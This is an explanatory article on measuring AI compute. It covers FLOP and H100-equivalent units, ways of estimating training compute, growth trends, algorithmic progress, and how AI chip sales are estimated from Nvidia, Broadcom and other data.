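# Trends in AI Compute, Hardware Efficiency and the Global Compute Shortage

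## What compute is and how it is counted

Compute, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the arithmetic that goes into building and running a model, and by extension the hardware that does the arithmetic. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and nearly all the work of making or using one is multiplication and addition. Companies do this work on specialised chips that only a few firms can make, and in 2026 they wanted more of these chips than they could buy. Estimates of how much compute exists, how fast it grows and how long the shortage might last all use the same few units. Several common confusions between these units make an estimate wrong by a factor of two or more.

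### Operations, chips and data centres

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part. Chips often multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in a single step. Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts that step as two FLOP. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres.) Some papers count it as one, so a reader has to double their totals before comparing them with totals that count it as two.

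FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. They differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. Manufacturers write "FLOPS" for the speed, which is easily mistaken for the plural of FLOP. Because the numbers are large, they are written with prefixes. A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second, and a petaFLOP/s is 10^15.

Models need this arithmetic at two stages, training and inference. Training sets the parameters. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and after each batch the training program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. This happens once per model and takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. The model reads the whole input at once (prefill),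 then writes the answer one token, or about three quarters of an English word, at a time (decode). Every request requires new computation, so the total compute used for inference rises with use.

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the best-known families. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor hold the parameters and feed them to the arithmetic circuits. HBM is itself in short supply. The H100, Nvidia's 2022 chip and the usual basis for comparison, has 80 gigabytes of HBM, can read from it at 3.35 terabytes per second and draws up to 700 watts, according to Nvidia.

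Hardly anyone uses such a chip alone. A server is a box that holds several of them (eight, in the standard H100 model), along with ordinary processors and networking equipment. A rack is the cabinet that holds the servers. In newer designs the whole rack works as one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, joins 36 ordinary processors and 72 GPUs, with 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory in total. A data centre is a building or group of buildings full of racks, with the cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation that keep them running.

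Owners tend to describe a data centre by its power, which can mean the power of the chips, the servers or the whole site. An H100 draws 700 watts, but a complete eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts by Epoch AI's figures, or 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database adds 14% for the other computing equipment on the site, and then 20% to 40% for cooling and other losses, depending on the owner. The total is 1.7 to 2.0 kilowatts per chip at full load. Dividing a site's total power by 700 watts therefore overstates the number of chips by a factor of two and a half to three.

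### Number formats

A computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits (0s and 1s). A 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, and a 16-bit format keeps two or three. An 8-bit format has at most 256 different values, and a 4-bit format has at most 16. These formats are usually called FP32, FP16 (or BF16, a variant), FP8 and FP4, with "INT" replacing "FP" for whole numbers. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* explains that longer formats are more precise but take more storage and computing. AI developers have found that their models work with surprisingly imprecise numbers, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

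Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. The wiring between memory and arithmetic circuits carries a fixed number of bits per clock tick, so it can carry twice as many numbers when each is half as long. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are also smaller, so more of them fit on the same silicon. Nvidia rates its GB200 rack at 360 petaFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, 720 for 8-bit and 1,440 for 4-bit, so a speed figure means little unless the number format is given.

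Those figures can also mislead because Nvidia has usually quoted speeds "with sparsity", meaning for calculations in which half of the parameters are zeros, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. Most real workloads do not have this pattern, so Epoch AI halves the quoted number to get the speed without sparsity, called the dense speed. The table gives the peak dense speed of each GPU, calculated from Nvidia's specifications.

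| GPU | 16-bit (petaFLOP/s) | 8-bit (petaFLOP/s) | 4-bit (petaFLOP/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 3.35 |
| GB200 rack, per GPU | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| GB300 rack, per GPU | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 19.2 |

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the same dense speeds for the GB200. The lower rows show that halving the number of bits doesn't always double the speed. Going from 8 to 4 bits triples the speed on the Nvidia GB300, and going from 16 to 8 bits more than quadruples it on Rubin, the next generation, because designers choose how much silicon to give each format. Published speeds also don't always need to be halved to account for sparsity. Nvidia labels its 8-bit figure for Rubin as dense, so halving it would give only half the chip's dense speed.

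### The H100-equivalent

Companies own mixtures of chips, so a plain count of chips says little. The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a mixed fleet as the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI takes a chip's dense 8-bit speed, because to its knowledge most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers, and divides by that of the H100:

H100e = number of chips × dense 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

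Nvidia quotes 720 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits for one GB200 rack, a figure that assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the rack delivers half that, or 360 petaFLOP/s. Dividing by the H100's 1.979 petaFLOP/s on the same basis gives about 182 H100 equivalents (H100e) per rack, or 2.5 for each of its 72 GPUs.

By the same calculation, a seventh-generation TPU is worth about 2.3 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Amazon's Trainium2 is worth about two thirds of an H100e, and the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, is worth 0.26. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data treats the Siyuan figure as uncertain because public specifications are scarce.

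Product names also cause counting errors. Strictly, a "GB200" is a board with two GPUs, and a "GB200 NVL72" is a rack of 72 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that when industry sources write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 single GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once presented shipments of 6 million Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the GB200). He had counted each of the two pieces of processor silicon in a package as a GPU, and by the usual count the number was 3 million.

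The H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed. A Rubin GPU is worth 8.8 H100e at 8 bits but only about 4 at 16 bits, and it reads its memory 5.7 times as fast as an H100. Which ratio matters depends on the job. Arithmetic is often not the bottleneck for inference, and *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the speed and cost of serving as a function of arithmetic, memory speed, network speed and network delay. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists among its recent work a November 2026 index for inference that accounts for memory and the links between chips. The H100e remains the common unit for adding up the world's chips and works well enough for that, but it doesn't measure how many answers they can produce per second.

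### Utilisation

No real workload reaches a chip's peak speed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload reaches, and Epoch AI puts it at around 30% to 50% for large training runs. The shortfall comes mostly from waiting for data from memory or from other chips. According to its specifications, an H100 can do about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so any task that does fewer operations per byte leaves arithmetic circuits idle.

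Utilisation links the speed of a fleet to the work it gets through:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

The largest training run that Epoch AI has on record is Grok 4's, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 is a model from xAI (now SpaceXAI). For example, 100,000 H100s training in 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation would do 7.9 × 10^19 useful operations a second and would take 73 days to complete a run of that size. The same run would take 97 days at 30% utilisation and 58 days at 50%.

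A utilisation percentage only makes sense against the chip's peak for the number format in use. A 16-bit run at 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak is at 20% of its 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. Cloud companies also use "utilisation" to mean the share of their chips that customers have rented, so a fleet can be fully utilised in that sense while every chip runs at a third of its peak.

### Four quantities that share a name

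A headline about "AI compute" may refer to any of four things.

The compute of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, like the figure for Grok 4. This total stays fixed once training ends.

A company's computing capacity is measured in H100e at a given date and includes all the chips it can use, whether or not it owns them. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies. A large part of Google's chips are unavailable to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents them to other firms or needs them for other products. Counting everything a parent company owns will therefore overstate a laboratory's capacity, while counting only the chips the laboratory itself owns may greatly understate it.

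Compute sold per quarter is a flow, the combined speed of the chips that designers sold or shipped in those three months. In the third quarter of 2026, for instance, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 Google TPUs, or 2 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate.

The compute stock is the sum of those flows to date. Epoch AI put it at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, including more than 10 million that designers sold that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips sold or shipped, some of which are still in crates or unfinished buildings. It also does not subtract Nvidia chips that have failed or gone out of service. When Epoch AI infers which chips a data centre holds, it assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and use. Measured by sales, the stock is an upper limit on the compute that is running, and it keeps rising even when quarterly sales fall.

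The four can grow at different rates for years. A developer can enlarge its training runs faster than the world adds chips by using a larger share of them, training for longer or raising utilisation. This can't continue indefinitely, because no run can use more chips than exist.

### From growth rates to doubling times

Some authors give growth as a multiple per year and others as a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, then after t years it has multiplied by g^t. Setting g^t equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time in years, and multiplying by 12 turns it into months:

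doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. Two rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) serve as a check. The training compute of leading language models grows 5× a year; ln 5 is 1.609, and 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.609 gives 5.2 months. Compute sold per quarter grows 2.5× a year; ln 2.5 is 0.916, which gives 9.1 months, or 9 after rounding. In the other direction, g = 2^(12 ÷ months). Epoch AI also states growth in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten, a year: 0.7 of them is 5× and 0.4 is 2.5×. The gap between those two rates widens quickly. Over two years, 5× a year makes 25-fold growth and 2.5× a year makes a little over sixfold.

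Amazon reported that revenue from Trainium2 grew 150% in one quarter of 2025, which means it reached 2.5 times the earlier amount, not 1.5 times. Because the period is three months, the 12 in the formula becomes a 3, which gives a doubling time of 2.3 months. The method assumes steady growth, but Amazon was opening very large new sites that year, and a jump in one quarter is no guide to growth in the next quarter, let alone the next year.

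With these units, we can ask whether demand for compute exceeds what the world's chips can deliver, which part of the supply chain limits production, and when supply will catch up. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leaders of most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get. Buyers in many markets say the same during temporary price jumps, so these statements alone don't show that the shortage will last. Scarce chips also need not mean worse AI for ordinary users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* points out that small, cheap models are improving fast enough to catch up with today's best.

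## Estimating the compute used to train a model and its growth

Few developers still publish how much compute a training run took, so most figures are estimates. An analyst can estimate compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on, or from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 with enough detail to use both methods.

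### From the size of the model

For every token of training text, a model makes a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass predicts the next token. The chip multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running total, which comes to 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters, and it needs two calculations of the same size. One finds how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer of the model. That adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6 per parameter per token:

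training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models describes a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists the same figure in its table of training runs.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the tokens before it. The compute needed for attention depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, processing 8,192 tokens at a time, attention adds 4% to 8% to the estimate, depending on whether the count includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model does not use. The percentage is higher for much longer texts. Tokens that a model processes twice count twice, so the number of "training tokens" can exceed the number of tokens in the text collection.

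Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many alternative blocks of parameters, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The unused blocks do no arithmetic, so the rule should be applied to the active parameters only. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's entry. Using the full trillion, the number companies tend to advertise, would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 31 times too much.

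### From the chips

The other method uses the formula from the previous section:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Meta reported that training the 405B model took 30.84 million H100-hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 H100-seconds. This is the product of the first two factors, and equals about 78 days on 16,384 chips, the most Meta used at once. Meta trained in 16-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak is 0.99 petaFLOP/s, so the chips could have done at most 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of the run. At 41%, the estimate is 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 19% above the result of the first method.

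Most of the gap arises because Meta measured utilisation while training was running normally, but its chip-hours also include time lost to failures and restarts. In one 54-day stretch, the company reported 466 interruptions and an effective training time of a little over 90%. Subtracting a tenth lowers the hardware estimate to about 4.0 × 10^25. Including the compute for attention raises the other estimate to between 3.9 and 4.1 × 10^25. The chip-hours may also include some work after the main run, so the close match is partly luck, but the two methods agreed to within 20% before any correction, which is close enough for studying growth.

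Large errors are easier to make with the hardware method. Using the H100's 8-bit peak instead of its 16-bit peak doubles the estimate for Llama. Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them on the backward pass, which adds up to 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If they include this recomputation in their utilisation figure, the hardware method gives an estimate up to a third higher than the 6-FLOP rule for the same run.

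### Reinforcement learning and secret runs

Learning to predict text is now only the first stage of training, called pretraining. In the next large stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and the training software makes the better attempts more likely. Writing a token takes a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per active parameter. Learning from it takes the usual 6. Approximately, then:

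reinforcement learning FLOP ≈ active parameters × (2 × tokens written + 6 × tokens learned from)

Developers rarely publish either number of tokens, so outsiders can't easily check how far an estimate from pretraining tokens alone falls short. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made from V3 mostly by reinforcement learning and released in January 2025, took an estimated 4.0 × 10^24 in total, about 18% more. Later models may have used far more compute for this extra stage. The hardware method tends to give estimates that are too high. During reinforcement learning, chips that generate tokens one at a time spend much of their time waiting for memory, so assuming the 40% utilisation of a pretraining run overstates the number of operations.

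When a company discloses nothing, an analyst has to guess each factor, and the errors multiply. Suppose news reports say that a laboratory trained a model on 100,000 H100s. If the run lasted 60 days at 30% utilisation in 16-bit numbers, it used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If it lasted 120 days at 50% utilisation in 8-bit numbers, it used 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly seven times as much. Both sets of assumptions are plausible, so a published estimate for a secret model should include a range about that wide, and an estimate that gives only a single figure is suspect.

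### Fitting the trend

To measure growth, an analyst takes the logarithm of each model's compute, plots it against the publication date and fits a straight line. The slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. The choice of models affects the estimate more than any other step.

OpenAI made the first well-known estimate in 2018. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. Its chart showed a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet, the image recognition model that set off the boom in neural networks, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Epoch AI's current figures for the same two models are 4.7 × 10^17 and 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, an increase of about 1,400-fold, or 4.2× a year. Much of OpenAI's rate therefore depends on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, at the end of the series.

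Sevilla and colleagues (2022) studied 123 models in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and found a slower rate. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months after it. They also found a separate group of very large models from late 2015, whose training compute started at a much higher level and doubled about every 10 months.

Two Epoch AI estimates of the growth in training compute are now the usual reference. The first covers all notable models since 2010, meaning those that meet at least one of several criteria for importance. The published rate is 4.4× a year, although the regression printed beneath it gives 4.7×, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. The second estimate is 5× a year, with an interval of 4× to 6×, for frontier language models since 2020, meaning those that were among the five largest by training compute when they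 came out.

| Estimate | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | largest runs since 2012 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | notable models since 2010 | 4× | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, regression | 428 notable models since 2010 | 4.7× (4.3–5.2) | 5.4 months |
| Epoch AI, frontier | five largest language models at each date, since 2020 | 5× (4–6) | 5.2 months |

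These intervals understate the real uncertainty. They measure how precisely the data determine the slope of the line, assuming that the individual estimates are unbiased and that the missing models resemble the included ones. Bias can distort the growth rate more than random error does. For example, if an analyst finds growth of 5× a year over five years, but the newest estimates are three times too high and the oldest are correct, the true rate is 4.0× a year.

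Even with a tight interval for the slope, the trend does not reliably predict the compute of a particular model. In the regression on notable models, the date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The models from the summer of 2025 alone range from a weather model at 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP to Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a difference of more than 50,000-fold.

The frontier rule also selects models by size rather than quality. It can therefore exclude a developer that gets excellent results from small runs while including one that wastes compute. This made little difference as long as the best models were also the largest.

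### More chips, better chips, longer runs

According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown since 2020 because developers used more chips at once, better chips and longer training runs. If utilisation is constant, the growth rates of these three factors multiply to give the total growth rate, so the total and any two of them are enough to calculate the third.

Training time is the easiest factor to observe. Epoch AI fitted a line to 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown 1.4× a year, with an interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. Comparing the hardware used in two record runs gives an estimate for chip speed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on Nvidia V100s, with a 16-bit peak of 0.125 petaFLOP/s, and xAI was using H100s, at 0.99 petaFLOP/s, for its Grok models in 2025. Chip speed therefore rose eightfold in about five years, or 1.5× a year. Dividing the 5×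 annual growth in training compute by these two rates leaves growth of 2.4× a year in the number of chips.

These rates multiply, so each one's share of the growth is proportional to its logarithm. More chips account for 54%, faster chips for 25% and longer runs for 21%. Epoch AI attributes a larger share, about a third, to longer runs, but its estimate starts in 2018. The chip figure is based on two models and would shift if utilisation had changed or if more of the later training used 8-bit numbers. Cost data provide a rough check on the total. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year and a dollar has bought about 1.35× as much computing as the year before, which implies that compute has grown about 4.7× a year.

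Longer runs will soon stop contributing to the growth in training compute, because a developer fixes much of a run's hardware and method at the start. Chips and methods improve during the run, and a competitor who starts later and finishes on the same date can use those improvements. At some point, the improvements are worth more than the extra training time.

The length at which this happens follows from a short calculation. Fix the finishing date and let the run last T years. The operations it performs are proportional to T. The hardware and methods are T years old at the finish, so if they improve g-fold a year together, each operation is worth g^(−T) as much as one performed with the latest chips and methods. The value of the run is proportional to T × g^(−T), which is highest when

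T = 1 ÷ ln g

Epoch AI uses growth rates of 3× a year for methods and 1.35× a year for hardware price-performance. Their product, g, is 4.05, so ln g is 1.40 and the run length T is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI's interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, though the date could be between August 2025 and September 2029.

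By the same formula, a run of six months or a full year is worth only about 6% less than the ideal run, while one of eighteen months is worth 30% less. Developers have good reasons to stop well short of the ideal length, such as releasing a product sooner. The calculation also assumes that nothing changes once the run has started, but Epoch AI thinks that in practice developers could add new chips partway through. They can also keep training an old model with newer methods, which makes it hard to say how long the run was.

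Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow 3.6× a year instead of 5× if the number of chips and their speed keep growing at the same rates. To restore 5× growth, developers would have to multiply the number of chips per run by 3.3 each year, by building larger sites faster or spreading one run over several sites.

### Testing the trend on 2026

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. We can test the growth trend by extending it from this point. At 5× a year, compute grows 125-fold in three years, so the largest training run by March 2026 would use 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The ends of the interval for the growth rate, 4× and 6× a year, give 1.3 × 10^27 and 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

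The trend held up fairly well up to mid-2025. It predicted 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, when Grok 4 was released with an estimated training compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This was a little over half the predicted amount, or about four months behind the trend.

The figure of "5× a year since 2020" describes growth in training compute quite well up to the middle of 2025, but it is mostly extrapolation after that because there is hardly any later data. The newest model in Epoch AI's regression is from September 2025. The regression can only use models with a compute estimate, so GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 are all absent. From March 2025 onwards it includes just four models above 10^25 FLOP, and one of those, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, is a preview.

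The best evidence on 2026 comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Anthropic later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). These models therefore used at least 26 times less compute than the run that the trend predicts for March 2026.

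That comparison is somewhat unfair because the trend describes the largest runs, not typical ones. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI have published nothing comparable about their 2026 models.

Nesov's revised estimate for the early Claude Opus 4 models shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. He had put their training compute at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, partly by working back from the price of using them. Under the 6-FLOP rule, that figure corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. After Kaplan's post he lowered these to 450 billion and 60, which give 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the earlier figure. He also now thinks that Anthropic trained in 16-bit numbers, which take about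 twice as much chip time per operation, so his hardware estimate fell only by half, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Both versions fit the public facts about price reasonably well, so those facts are weak evidence of training compute.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which gives indirect evidence of how its training compute has changed. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs, better methods or better data could each produce such a drop, and the loss curve alone isn't enough to distinguish between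 them.

If the largest training runs have stayed small, a lack of chips can't be the reason. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit numbers, it could complete the predicted run of 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in about 25 days. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* records that Anthropic's spending on compute has also grown about 4× a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But laboratories also need chips for experiments, producing training data and serving customers, which leaves fewer for the final training run.

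It is safer to forecast with a range of growth rates than to extend the old trend of 5× a year. That trend can serve as the high case. A reasonable low case is 2.3× a year, which is how fast the record for training compute would have grown since GPT-4 if no run had exceeded Grok 4 by December 2026, seventeen months after its release. The disclosures so far make the lower part of the range more plausible than it looked a year earlier, but they come from one company.

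### Getting more from the same compute

Anthropic could lead with small runs because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as developers find better ways to arrange a model, adjust its parameters and choose its training data. The forum post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* puts the gain from Muon, a method for updating parameters, at about 2×. Moonshot used a version of Muon for Kimi K2. Researchers usually call the combined effect of such improvements algorithmic progress, and express it as the factor by which the compute for a fixed capability falls each year.

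Measuring this factor requires a scale of capability that covers several years, but models soon get nearly everything right on any single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. It gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, chosen so that an S-shaped function of the difference between them predicted the model's score on that test. The resulting capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

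Next they related capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability improves with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models within each generation differ in compute but not in method. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, the formula gives b for every other model. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The natural logarithm of the compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, a year. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed falls roughly sixfold each year.

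The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1× (no progress) to 50×, mostly because of k. The first two Llama generations give 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why. They also assumed that better methods help small and large runs equally.

Other estimates spread over much of this range:

- *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) has an informal guess of 4.5× a year.
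- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the decline at several times a year and possibly ten times or more, and warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change an estimate by close to a factor of ten.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 16× to 60×.

The last figure is so high partly because the MIRI analysis tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute, however long after the first model to reach it. Developers who come later know that the level is achievable and often how others achieved it. They may also train on text written by stronger models, whose compute isn't counted in their own total. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded models trained to imitate larger ones. The MIRI catch-up rate is relevant to predicting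 when a small developer can match today's best model, and the lower figures to predicting what a frontier developer can do with its next run.

Faster progress in methods also shortens the best length for a training run. If methods improve 6× a year instead of 3×, the run-length formula gives 5.7 months instead of 8.6. If Ho and colleagues' central estimate is right, the longest frontier runs may already be near the point where extra time stops helping.

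### Training compute as a guide to capability

When training methods improve quickly, the size of a training run means little without its date. If their efficiency grows 6× a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in March 2026 is equivalent to one using 216 times as much compute with the methods of March 2023, or about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute. If efficiency doesn't improve (1× a year), the same run is equivalent to about five times GPT-4's training compute.

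A model's release date isn't enough to estimate its training compute. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, three days before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used more than six times as much compute, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, at 2.22 against 2.09. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an advantage in the tests because it could write long chains of reasoning before answering, which GPT-4.5 couldn't do. Reinforcement learning made those chains useful.

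Kaplan's post has similar evidence from inside the companies, which *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports in detail. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them and scored 137. Anthropic tested its competitor's models in their public configurations, so the index isn't a strict comparison between companies, but these four models are all from OpenAI.

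Training compute matters for regulation because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers have special safety duties. The same article reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Such a developer would still need many chips, since he thinks compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

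Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have dominated progress in recent years, but the figures from Ho and colleagues suggest a more even split between algorithms and compute, at least up to 2025. At constant compute, better methods raise capability by about 0.30 a year on their scale. Compute growing 5× a year adds k × ln 5, or 0.27. The sum, 0.57, is close to the 0.55 a year that they measured at the frontier. If compute per run grew by only 2.3× a year, it would contribute 0.14 and progress would slow by about a quarter. Kaplan can see far more of the recent work than outsiders can, and his statement covers 2026, which Ho and colleagues' data do not, so both may be right about their own periods.

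But the split assumes that methods improve at the same speed whether or not runs get larger, and this may be false. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises experiments by the research group MIT FutureTech on the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations tested gave small gains that were the same at every scale, and together these came to less than 10×. Most of the total gain came from a few innovations that save little compute in small runs and more as runs get larger. If this is right, some of what Ho and colleagues count as better methods is a result of growing compute, and a long shortage of chips would slow progress in methods as well as growth in compute.

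## Counting the world's AI chips and who uses them

Chip designers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so any figure for the world's stock is an estimate. The most complete public estimates come from Epoch AI, which uses company accounts where it can and fills the gaps with analysts' reports and surveys of data centres.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells the most AI chips and reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI takes off a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest between chip models using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each part by an estimated price:

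chips sold = hardware revenue × the model's share of it ÷ average price

In the year to January 2025, for example, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion, or about $99 billion after taking off 3%. The H100 and the H200, a version with more memory, brought in roughly 80% of that at around $28,200 each, or 2.8 million chips. The H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules, brought in about 13% at around $12,200 each, or 1.1 million chips. Reuters reported a similar analysts' estimate of about 1 million H20s for 2024.

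Price is the input most likely to be wrong. Epoch AI estimates that H100s and H200s sold for $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024, and that range alone moves the estimated number of chips between 2.5 and 3.2 million. Nvidia also sells some GPUs inside complete servers. One cost breakdown puts the price of an eight-GPU H100 server 38% above that of the GPUs alone, so applying the server price to every sale would undercount the chips by more than a quarter.

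In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive disclosed sales figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's estimates. Excluding China, the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s and, by the usual count, 3 million Blackwells. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. If a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents, the disclosed sales come to 11.5 million H100 equivalents and the estimated sales to 10.7 million. The estimated total is only 7% too low because the overestimate of H100s and H200s partly offsets the 15% underestimate of Blackwells.

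Estimates for the other designers rest on less data. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders the production. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of it to TPUs. Neither company publishes a price, so Epoch AI estimates it by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the seventh-generation TPU. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

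Epoch AI at first greatly overestimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In January 2026 it put the total at 2.5 million, but a month later Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI had estimated how many were at two large sites, partly from satellite images, and then guessed what share of the total those sites held. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other people's estimates. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, the research firm Bernstein 700,000 and the US Commerce Department 200,000, though the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

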